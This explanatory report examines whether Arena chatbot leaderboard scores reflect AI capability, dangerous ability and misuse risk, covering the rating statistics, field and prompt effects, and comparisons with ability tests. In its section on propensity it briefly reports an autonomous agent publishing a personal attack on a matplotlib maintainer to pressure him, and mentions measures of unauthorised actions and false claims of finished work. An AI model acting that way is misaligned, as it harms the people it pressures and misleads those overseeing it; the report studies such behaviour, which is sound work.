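# Whether crowd-sourced chatbot rankings indicate AI capability and risk

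## How the rankings are made, and what capability and risk mean

Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. The company that runs the site, also called Arena, turns the votes into a score for each model and publishes the models in order of score. The site is the largest leaderboard of this kind and was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, until January 2026. Developers cite high rankings when they release models. Journalists and official reports present the ranking as a sign of how capable a model is, and sometimes of how dangerous it could be. Whether a higher-ranked model is more capable and whether it is more dangerous are separate questions, though people often confuse them.

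### From a prompt to a score

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their responses side by side without names. The visitor can vote straight away or keep talking to both models until one seems better (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The voting options are model A, model B, a tie and "both are bad". The models' names appear right after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Some of the models are unreleased, and developers enter them under code names to see how the public responds.

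The visitor chooses the question and decides what makes a good answer. Nobody supplies a marking scheme or checks the facts, such as whether a letter gets tenancy law right. Chiang and colleagues chose paired comparison because a large crowd has no common grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they like better. Most conversations were short. In the first 243,000 votes, up to January 2024, they averaged 1.3 turns, with prompts of about 95 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 77% were in English.

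Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and that since May it has counted those votes too. These battles have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. They also introduced biases towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat, and Arena now corrects for both.

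To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every contestant a single strength score. If R_A and R_B are the Arena scores of two models, the chance that A wins a battle with a clear winner is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A leads B by 100 points. The exponent is then −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 gives 0.64, so A should win about 64 of every 100 decisive votes and lose the other 36. Other leads convert in the same way:

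| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so no score marks the point where a model becomes competent. Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with base *e* instead of 10, and one unit on their scale equals about 174 Arena points.

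To calculate the scores, a program searches for the set that would have made the visitors' actual votes most probable. It can compare two models that never faced each other, because their results against other models link them. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, because votes between closely matched models reduce the uncertainty most. The program then weights each vote to correct for this uneven sampling. Arena also adds terms to the calculation for style control, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* made the code public, so outsiders can run the program themselves.

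A different batch of votes would have produced slightly different scores, so Arena shows a confidence interval beside each score. This is a range that accounts for the random variation, and it narrows as votes accumulate. Since November 2025, Arena has also published two versions of each model's rank. The raw rank is the model's place in order of score, and the rank spread is the range from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow.

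Suppose three hypothetical models score 1500, 1496 and 1480, each give or take 5 points. Their raw ranks are first, second and third. But the first model's interval runs from 1495 to 1505 and the second's from 1491 to 1501. Because these intervals overlap, either model might be ahead, and both get a rank spread of 1 to 2. The third model's interval ends at 1485, below both of the others, so its rank spread is 3. Headlines that name a new number one usually use the raw rank.

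### The boards and where they came from

Arena's *How It Works* lists fourteen leaderboards, which do not all use the same kind of evidence. The text board covers general conversation and is the one people usually mean by "the Arena ranking". On the web development board, visitors compare working pages and apps that the models built.

The expert board keeps only the most demanding prompts, which a filter selects for specificity and depth of reasoning. These are 5.5% of the total, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). "Expert" describes the prompt, and the voter is whoever typed it, who may or may not be able to judge the reply.

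The agent board does not use paired votes. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and searching the web. Arena explained at the board's launch in June 2026 that it assigns a model at random to each working session and records whether the user marks the task a success, whether praise outnumbers complaint, whether the model acts on corrections, how it handles failed commands, and whether it calls tools that do not exist. A model's score is its estimated effect on those outcomes compared with the average model. This is closer to a record of work done than a paired vote is, though much of it still depends on what the user noticed. Arena has revised several of these measures since the launch, most recently in November 2026.

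Since July 2026, the boards have also carried automated ratings, which Arena (2026) offers as a stopgap while human votes come in for new models.

The platform began in April 2023 as a research experiment by doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, working as part of LMSYS, a research collective. The first table, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models on 4,700 votes from a single week. It used Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts both players' ratings after every game. The team later moved to Bradley–Terry scores because they give better statistical estimates. In September 2024 the project moved from the LMSYS website to its own, lmarena.ai. In April 2025 its founders formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., when about a million people visited the site each month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. When the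 company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, it put the figure at more than 5 million. By June, Arena (2026) reported over 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, and the company was also selling evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

### Capability, dangerous ability, propensity, safeguards and misuse risk

The words "powerful", "unsafe" and "risky" cover at least five different properties, and a model can be high on one and low on another. People who discuss AI risk often treat these properties as one.

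Capability is what a model can do when it is prompted properly and given the tools the job needs. For example, a model that can work out a correct household budget from legible photos of receipts and a spreadsheet has that capability, even if it produced nonsense in response to a careless first request. Ability tests measure capability by scoring a model against correct answers or completed tasks. Each test covers a narrow skill, so researchers combine many tests to measure general capability. One such aggregate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after the model's release in March 2023.

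Dangerous ability is capability in an area where its use could do serious harm, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. For example, a model has dangerous ability if it can read the code of a small shop's website, find a flaw and write a program that copies every customer's card details. The shop's own security tester would want the same skill, but it is still dangerous because of the harm it permits, whatever the user intends.

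Propensity is how readily a model takes a harmful action that is open to it. Any agent that can tidy a folder can also delete the files in it, and agents differ in whether they do so without asking. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Writing the attack took no unusual skill, so an ability test would have given little warning of it.

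Tests of propensity therefore have to put a model in situations that could lead it to misbehave. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) did this with 904 scenarios in which models faced conflicting instructions, had access to simulated tools, or came under growing pressure over several turns. Arena began measuring propensity in October 2026 with its Alignment Index, which covers 27 models and is based on 90,000 agent sessions (Arena, 2026). The index counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and claims to have finished work that the model never did. It has its own leaderboard, separate from the text ranking, and a high place on one does not by definition imply anything about a model's place on the other.

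Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and access limits meant to keep people from misusing a model's abilities. A chatbot that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one, so its refusal is evidence only about its safeguards.

Misuse risk is the expected harm from people misusing a model, calculated by weighting the damage from each possible outcome by its probability. It depends on the model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards, who can access it and what they want, so two equally capable models can pose different risks. A model that adds little to what a skilled attacker can already do might still raise the risk considerably if it makes many unskilled attackers competent.

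Access differs most sharply between open-weight and proprietary models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The download does not include the filters on the developer's website, users can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall copies. A proprietary model stays on its developer's computers, where the company can screen requests and close accounts, and the company usually does not disclose the model's size. Arena ranks both kinds on the same boards, and visitors cannot tell which is which during a battle.

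### From rank to risk

Using a leaderboard to judge danger assumes that a higher rank indicates greater general capability, that greater general capability indicates more dangerous abilities, and that more dangerous abilities indicate a higher risk of misuse. People seldom state these assumptions, and each could be wrong for its own reasons.

Arena's first table shows why it is hard to infer general capability from rank. Four of its nine models, each with about 13 billion parameters, were Meta's LLaMA and three models built by training it further. The original LLaMA scored 932. Alpaca, which Stanford had trained to follow instructions, scored 1008, and Koala, a dialogue model from Berkeley's AI research lab, scored 1082. Vicuna, which LMSYS had trained on conversations shared by users, ranked first with 1169. By the rating formula, Vicuna's 237-point lead over LLaMA means it would win about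 80% of decisive votes between the two. Some of that lead may come from new ability. Some surely comes from ability that LLaMA already had but that further training made easier to use, because a model without such training tends to continue a text instead of answering a question. The votes alone cannot show how much of the lead comes from each.

General capability is an average over many skills, and dangerous ability depends on only a few of them. The two probably rise together, since a model that programs well has most of what it needs to attack software. But a developer could limit a model's skill in one area, for instance by leaving certain biology texts out of the training data, so two models with the same average might differ widely in dangerous ability.

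Even if both of these steps hold up fairly well, they do not add up to a reliable link between rank and dangerous ability. Suppose that across many models rank has a correlation of 0.8 with general capability, and general capability has a correlation of 0.8 with dangerous ability. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities move in perfect step, and 0 means no linear relation.) Those two figures leave the correlation between rank and dangerous ability anywhere within

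0.8 × 0.8 ± √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.64 ± 0.36

which is to say, anywhere from 0.28 to 1. Only a direct comparison of the two would narrow that range.

Misuse risk depends on a model's dangerous abilities and on the conditions around it, including its safeguards, its price, its users, and whether its weights are open. A proprietary model at the top of the text leaderboard, behind strict filters, may well carry less misuse risk than an open-weight model twenty places lower. A model's propensity to cause harm needs separate evidence, because a model can harm people even when no user intends it.

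## What the statistical model lets a score say

Some limits on what an Arena score can show come from the Bradley–Terry formula itself, and no number of extra votes would remove them.

### Scores without a zero

The table gives the scores of three invented models, first on an Arena-like scale and then after subtracting 1,200 or 1,500 points from each.

| Model | Score | Score minus 1,200 | Score minus 1,500 |
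|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 300 | 0 |
| B | 1400 | 200 | −100 |
| C | 1200 | 0 | −300 |

Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the scores in every column predict the same votes: A beats B in 64% of decisive battles, B beats C in 76%, and A beats C in 85%. Votes alone therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point. In Arena's founding paper, Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero and measured the others relative to it.

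So C's zero does not mean that C can do nothing. A gap stated as a percentage of the score, as Stanford's annual AI Index has done, also depends on an arbitrary constant. A's lead over B is 7% of B's original score, but 50% of B's score after subtracting 1,200. Under the formula, A can be "twice as good" as B only in the sense that visitors prefer A at odds of two to one, which requires a lead of about 120 points.

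The gaps also don't show progress that all models share. Suppose every developer replaced its model next year, and each new model had the same odds against its rivals as the old one had. The gaps would be identical, even if every new model could do something that no old one could. Older models that stayed on the board would reveal part of the change, because the new models would beat them more often. But this would show only that visitors prefer the new models, not what they can do.

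### A ranking by average win rate

Arena's visitors differ in taste and ask for different things, and the basic Bradley–Terry formula has no term for either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to such mixed votes ranks the options by Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. This gives the same order as the candidates' average win rates against all the others. Their paper was about training chatbots on human feedback, which commonly uses the same formula.

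Sorting models by score produces the same list as sorting them by average win rate. The program adjusts the scores until the average win rate the formula predicts for each model matches its actual average, and a model with a higher score always has a higher predicted average.

The proof assumes unlimited votes and an equal chance of drawing each pair of models. Arena weights votes to estimate the scores that equal sampling would give. With style control, the published order may not exactly match the Borda order.

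A model's average win rate depends on which other models are on the board. Suppose A beats B in 55% of battles and beats C in 60%, while B beats C in 80%. A's average win rate is 57.5% and B's is 62.5%, so B ranks first. If C leaves the board, only the battles between A and B remain, and A ranks first with 55% even though neither model has changed.

This reversal could not happen if the formula described the votes perfectly. A's 55% win rate against B corresponds to a 35-point lead, and B's 80% against C corresponds to 241 points, so A should lead C by 276 points and win 83% of their battles instead of 60%. The more real votes depart from the formula, the more the choice of opponents can affect the scores.

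In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) recalculated the scores from a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes for 55 models, leaving out one family of models at a time, and compared the order of the rest. Including a family could move another model by up to four places. For example, a modified version of Google's Gemma 2 ranked two places higher when the other Gemma models were in the data.

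Some of this movement was noise, because deleting the same number of battles at random also reshuffled the order. For 38% of models, though, adding or removing a single other model gave a larger boost than random deletion could. The live text board has more than 5 million votes, which should shrink the noise but not the effect of the field itself. (Developers could exploit that effect by entering extra models.)

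### Which prompts, and whose votes

The mix of prompts matters in a similar way. Suppose model E is best on easy prompts, model H is best on hard ones, and model M is mediocre on both.

| Battle | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| E against H | E wins 60% | H wins 90% |
| E against M | E wins 70% | Each wins 50% |
| H against M | H wins 60% | H wins 90% |

E's average win rate is 65% on easy prompts and 30% on hard ones. H's is 50% on easy prompts and 90% on hard ones. If h is the share of prompts that are hard, the overall averages in per cent are

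E: 65 − 35h  H: 50 + 40h

The two are equal when 15 = 75h, or h = 0.2. E leads if fewer than a fifth of prompts are hard, and H leads if more are. On Arena, 5.5% of prompts pass the expert filter, which is less than a fifth, and about a third pass the looser "hard" filter, which is more.

| Share of hard prompts | E | H | M | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 63.1% | 52.2% | 34.7% | E |
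| 20% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 34.0% | E and H tie |
| One third | 53.3% | 63.3% | 33.3% | H |

The rankings can therefore change when different people visit or when visitors ask different questions, even if the models stay the same. When Arena began to count votes from interrupted one-model chats, it warned that scores might shift slightly, partly because it was also adding older votes of that kind.

Fleisig and colleagues produced a much larger shift by adding copies of Hungarian battles to their data, up to about a tenth of the total. The model Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th. This is an extreme case, and because they accepted any language with at least 20 battles, part of such a jump may be luck in a small sample that they copied many times.

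Arena's team ran into the problem of changing conditions in 2023, when it began scoring two versions of GPT-4 separately. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that the March version would win about 57% of decisive votes between them. Chiang and colleagues offered three possible explanations: visitors and their prompts had changed over the summer, the March version had never been compared with the models added after July, or visitors really preferred the March version. They put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. This counts somewhat against the first two explanations, though 1,000 votes is a small sample.

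Two very different groups of voters can produce identical scores, even with the same prompts and the same models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of people rank the models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the other population, opinions are scattered, but everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Every pair of models splits the vote 60 to 40 in both populations, so both produce the same Bradley–Terry order, with *a* first and *f* last.

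In the scattered population, anyone who tries only the top three models will find their favourite, but in the divided population, 40% of people will find only the three models they like least. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule that, for any model outside the top three, no more than a third of users may prefer it to all three. The ordinary ranking breaks this rule in the divided population, and they found that it can also break such rules in experiments built on Arena data.

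Votes also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and each gains 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot leaves that information out, while each of the others loses 10. The average effect is a loss, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, but the change wins the vote by 80 to 20. Misuse risk depends on the size of the harm, which a win rate doesn't measure.

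### Where similar models break the odds

The formula also implies that odds multiply across comparisons. If visitors prefer model A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C at 6 to 1. This rule follows from an axiom, published by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available.

A year later, the economist Gérard Debreu objected with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which others retold as a red bus and a blue bus. People choose between a bus and a car largely by taste, but between two nearly identical buses they can compare only the few details that differ, so if one has cleaner seats, almost everyone will take it. Votes between nearly identical chatbots should then be more one-sided than the general appeal of each would suggest.

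AI models come in families of near-copies. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the product rule on 1.8 million Arena votes for 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They sorted the pairs by family relation before using any votes. For each relation they then estimated a multiplier, k:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (A's score − B's score)

The value of k was fixed at 1 for unrelated models. A higher k means votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. A smaller set of 135,634 votes from 2025 provided a check on newer models.

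| Relation | Example | k in 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | k in 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 of March and June 2023 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Same developer, different generation | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

With k at 1.37, a model that the scores predict will win 70% of decisive votes against another actually wins 76%. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the 8B version, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The direct result corresponds to a lead of about 105 Arena points, instead of the implied 73. The 2025 figures differ from the formula in the same direction. Together they differ by more than chance would explain, but each one alone is borderline.

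The cause is less certain. In the 2025 votes, the similarity in wording between two models' answers predicted the effect so well that adding family labels barely improved the prediction, though the labels did help in the 2024 votes. Bakshi and colleagues could not rule out that the pattern comes from different kinds of visitors rather than from close comparison of similar answers.

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can be used to test the product rule but not the whole axiom. To test the axiom, Bakshi and colleagues had AI judges choose among three answers to each of 200 Arena prompts. Some sets contained two near-copies and an outsider. In others, an unrelated answer of similar strength replaced one of the copies. The odds of judges choosing the outsider over the remaining copy were about 10% higher when the third answer was a near-copy, as expected from the bus example.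 When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average effect fell to about 3% and might be zero. People may also choose differently from AI judges.

The size of the effect depends on how one handles ties, although every estimate here is above 1. Since 2023 Arena's calculation has treated a tie as half a win and half a loss. In Bakshi and colleagues' data, 44% of votes between versions of one model were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models, so near-copies tend either to tie or to separate clearly. The figure of 1.37, which leaves ties out, falls to 1.19 under Arena's half-win rule and to 1.21 under a formula that gives ties their own probability. The multiplier for sizes is 1.10 under the half-win rule and 1.23 under the formula with ties.

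The half-win rule also treats two useless answers the same as two excellent ones if the program counts "both are bad" as a tie. This discards the only absolute judgement that the voting buttons allow.

A statistical framework from 2024 adds ties and covariance to the calculation. Covariance measures how far the appeal of two models rises and falls together from one battle to the next. Shared variation cancels out when a visitor compares the two models, so less random variation remains to obscure which is better. Bakshi and colleagues express the link as k = 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' variations and is zero for unrelated models. A k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

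They reran the covariance model, which needs four extra parameters for every AI model. It reduced the error in predicting unseen votes by at most 0.02%, and it did worse than the plain formula on unseen pairs of AI models. Their own correction uses six extra parameters in all, for family relations and ties. It reduced the error by about 0.1%, nearly all of which came from accounting for ties.

These gains are tiny, and the plain formula is good enough for most readers of the leaderboard. It is not good enough for readers who want to know how much a new version has improved on its predecessor. The published scores understate that gap by about 9% on the log-odds scale in the 2023–24 data. In simulations, an error of about 2.5 percentage points in the win rate remained however many votes the two models collected against other opponents. Direct battles between the two models avoid this error.

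### When one dimension is enough, and what it misses about danger

A single score is a useful summary when models that are better at one kind of task are also better at others. If H had beaten E on easy prompts as well as hard ones, and had done at least as well as E against M, no mix of prompts could have put E ahead. If A beats B and also does better than B against every other opponent, A stays ahead of B no matter which other opponents are removed.

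Arena votes fit a single scale of scores better than the invented reversals do. For unrelated models, Bakshi and colleagues compared direct results with those implied by shared opponents and found a slope of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match. About 89% of votes compare unrelated models, so correcting for model families hardly changes the ranking. The corrected and uncorrected rankings have a rank correlation of 0.9999, and no model moves by more than 8 points. Methods that allow for rock-paper-scissors patterns, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, barely improve predictions of new votes.

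This is good evidence that one dimension describes the votes, but it does not establish what that dimension is. General capability could produce the pattern, but so could a general skill at writing answers that visitors like. Ability tests are needed to distinguish the two.

Even if the dimension is general capability, a dangerous ability may matter too rarely to change the score measurably. Suppose a model acquires a skill that matters in one prompt out of 10,000, and it now wins all of the battles on those prompts instead of half. Its average win rate rises by 0.005 percentage points, which is about 0.03 of an Arena point against an equal opponent. Reducing the 95% margin of error to that size would take roughly 400 million votes for this one model, about five times Arena's total for all models as of June 2026. Removing the skill would lower the score by the same small amount.

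Other dangers depend on whether a model can finish a job at all. Suppose stealing a company's customer records takes ten steps, and A completes all ten but B reliably fails at the last. On everyday prompts, visitors might prefer A in 52% of decisive battles, giving it a 14-point lead. Two models that both fail at the first step could also be 14 points apart.

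## How Arena scores compare with ability tests

Researchers have compared Arena scores with ability tests to find out whether Arena votes reflect general capability. The two mostly agree across a wide range of models but often disagree near the top of the leaderboard.

### Single tests, 2024 and 2025

Spangher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Project MPG*, wanted a cheap way to sum up a model's ability in one number. They gave fourteen models, from GPT-4o to small open-weight models, a set of mostly multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and combined the results into an index. Arena scores had a correlation of 0.92 with this index and 0.77 with MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

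Those are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves. When Spangher and colleagues compared only the order of the models, the result reversed, with correlations of 0.69 for their own index and 0.85 for MMLU. With so few models, a few changes in rank can cause such a reversal. For about thirteen models, the usual 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so the study is good evidence of a relation but not of its strength.

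A test of logic gave a similar correlation. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 29 models whether one sentence follows from others. For example, if Chris finished the race whenever Alex did, and Chris did not finish, does it follow that Alex did not? Some questions used nonsense words so that models could not rely on knowledge of the world. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 90% (guessing would give 50%). It had a correlation of 0.81 with Arena scores, 0.85 with MMLU scores and 0.75 with scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

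Arena scores predicted the logic results about as well as two ability tests did. Few visitors are likely to ask such logic questions, which suggests that the votes reflect something broader than how well models answer visitors' prompts. But the models ranged from Code Llama 7B to Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly sixty times larger, and almost any sensible measure would rank those two correctly.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, found little relation between models' Arena scores and their common-sense scores. They tested 35 models on 4,407 everyday statements, such as the claim that accountants are good at maths. A model scored well if it agreed with the majority of human raters and predicted what the majority would think. For the 24 models that had an Arena score, the correlation was 0.22, with a 95%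 interval from −0.21 to 0.57. One version of GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 90 Arena points, but their common-sense scores were 78.4% and 76.8%.

This counts against Arena less than it seems to, because the study measured agreement with popular opinion and had no independently correct answers. Claude 3 Opus lost marks for rejecting the saying that eighty per cent of success is showing up. Only 57% of the raters accepted the saying, and the model had correctly predicted that most people would. Flan-T5-XXL, a small open-weight model, scored 80.4%, about the same as the best version of GPT-4 in the study. A test that rates those two models about equally probably doesn't measure general capability, so a close match with Arena scores would be surprising.

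### Broad indices in 2026

Arena scores are better compared with a broad index than with any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, puts results from 41 benchmarks on one scale. It leaves out leaderboards with chess-style ratings, such as Arena's, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Any agreement between the index and Arena therefore does not come from Arena votes being counted in both.

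The largest comparison comes from *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test outdated models. It used the Epoch index to measure how far each paper's models were behind the best available, and Arena scores as an alternative scale. Across 53 models, the two scales had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.96) and a rank correlation of 0.92. This is the best evidence that a model's place on Arena reflects its general capability, at least across the field as a whole.

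Other 2026 studies found weaker agreement. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured capability with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and compared it with six other measures on 20 models. The rank correlation was lowest for Arena scores, at 0.75, and highest for the company's coding index and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, both at 0.97. The correlation for GPQA Diamond may be partly automatic, since it was one of the seven tests in the 2025 version of the Intelligence Index. Another of the six measures was each model's release date. Because Arena scores had the lowest correlation, release date must have tracked the index at least as closely as they did in this sample.

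*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave in small teams, such as when a teammate withholds a key fact or pushes for an unsafe shortcut. To separate teamwork from ability, the study scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. Even so, across 17 models, the teamwork scores correlated at 0.92 with the Artificial Analysis index (95% interval 0.87 to 0.97) and at 0.76 with Arena.

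The lowest figure from 2026 is a rank correlation with Arena of 0.41, from *LivingArena* (2026), which is unrelated to the voting site. In its test, models write questions aimed at one another's weaknesses and answer the questions that others write. Only ten models took part, and the correlation with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was even lower, at 0.31. Writing questions that exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses may be a different skill from those that Arena and MMLU-Pro measure.

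| Study | Arena scores compared with | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spangher and colleagues, 2024 | MMLU | 13 or so | 0.77 | about 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Spangher and colleagues, 2024 | Their own index | 13 or so | 0.92 | about 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Holliday and colleagues, 2024 | Logic questions | up to 29 | 0.81 | about 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with human common sense | 24 | 0.22 | −0.21 to 0.57 |
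| Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 53 | 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| *AI Revealed Preferences*, 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 20 | 0.75 (ranks) | about 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Teamwork | 17 | 0.76 | about 0.4 to 0.9 |
| *LivingArena*, 2026 | Questions written by rival models | 10 | 0.41 (ranks) | about −0.3 to 0.8 |

The intervals with "about" are rough, calculated from the number of models using the standard formula for a correlation. Most are so wide that the studies don't contradict one another. An Arena correlation of 0.75 is also not unusual for an ability test, since the median rank correlation was 0.73 when Epoch AI compared benchmarks with each other.

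### Why a high correlation says little about the top ten

Taller adults tend to be better at basketball, but height predicts skill much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. A correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample is similar on one of the two measures.

Epoch AI warns about its own figures that two tests covering a long period will correlate highly, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Tests of recent models alone may disagree. The forum post *What is LMArena actually measuring* uses a published trend in which leading models' Arena scores rose by about 159 points a year. Based on its release date alone, GPT-5 should have scored about 1406, and it scored 1442 at its high reasoning setting. Much of the agreement between Arena and ability tests could therefore come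 from newer models doing better on both.

The correlation of 0.93 from *Frontier Lag* can show how much a lead of a given size is worth. Suppose the 53 models' Arena scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. (The standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, and 100 is an assumption.) A model with a 100-point lead should then be ahead on the Epoch index by 0.93 of that index's standard deviation. But models also scatter around this trend by √(1 − 0.934²) = 0.36 standard deviations, and the gap between two models scatters by √2 times as much, or 0.51. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the chances are:

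| Lead on Arena | Expected lead on the index, in standard deviations | Chance that the Arena leader is also ahead on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.02 | 51% |
| 15 points | 0.14 | 61% |
| 50 points | 0.47 | 82% |
| 100 points | 0.93 | 97% |
| 200 points | 1.87 | over 99.9% |

With the same correlation, we can therefore be almost certain which of two models will do better on ability tests if their Arena scores are far apart, but have almost no idea if their scores are close. If the real spread of Arena scores is wider than 100 points, a small lead is even weaker evidence that a model will do better.

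The top models on the leaderboard had very similar scores in early September 2026. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the Arena boards, gives these scores for the text board in the week from 31 August to 6 September. The labels in brackets show how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 |
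| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1502 ± 4 | 60,103 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | 1499 ± 10 | 3,240 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ± 3 | 76,015 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ± 4 | 61,238 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1494 ± 9 | 5,125 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (high) | 1493 ± 5 | 35,174 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 |

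Only 15 points separate first place from tenth, which means that the first model would win 52% of decisive votes against the tenth. The ten scores have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If *r* is the correlation for all models and *u* is the top ten's spread as a fraction of the full spread, the correlation to expect within the top ten is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With *r* at 0.934 and *u* at 5.5/100, this comes to 0.14. Even that is too high, because the margins of error imply that more than a third of the variation among these ten scores is sampling noise.

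Claude Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 2 points apart, well within the margin of error. More votes did not separate them. In July, when Fable 5 had only 7,252 votes, IT之家 reported scores of 1505 ± 8 for Fable 5 and 1504 ± 4 for Opus 4.6. By the last week of November, Fable 5 had more than 45,000 votes, and the scores were 1504 ± 4 and 1503 ± 3. Visitors seem to like the two models about equally on ordinary prompts.

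Arena's other boards hardly separate this pair either. On the September coding board, which covers coding questions in ordinary chat, Opus 4.6 scored 1552 and Fable 5 scored 1551. On the web development board, Fable 5 was eighth with 1629. Opus 4.6 was not in the top ten, so if it was listed, it scored no more than the tenth model's 1625. This hints that Fable 5 was better at building things, but the gap could be as small as 4 points, which is far too little to settle it.

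The September text board also puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 1493 ± 5, below the older Opus 4.6, at 1505 ± 4, and their intervals don't overlap. On the web development board, however, Opus 5 was seventh at the same setting with 1661 and third at its maximum setting with 1688, both well above the cut-off that Opus 4.6 missed. Someone who read the text board as a capability ranking would have concluded that the newer model was less capable than the older one.

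### How harder work separates tied models

A later pair of models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, shows the problem better. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects in which judges find the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21%.

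The two models had nearly equal scores on the text board. For the week of 23 to 29 November, IT之家 listed Opus 5.5 fifth with 1507 ± 6 and Fable 5.2 eighth with 1502 ± 8, with Opus 4.6 between them at 1503. The week before, when Fable 5.2 entered the table, IT之家 listed Opus 5.5 at 1506 ± 6 and Fable 5.2 at 1503 ± 9. If anything, Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead, though it could do half as many of the projects.

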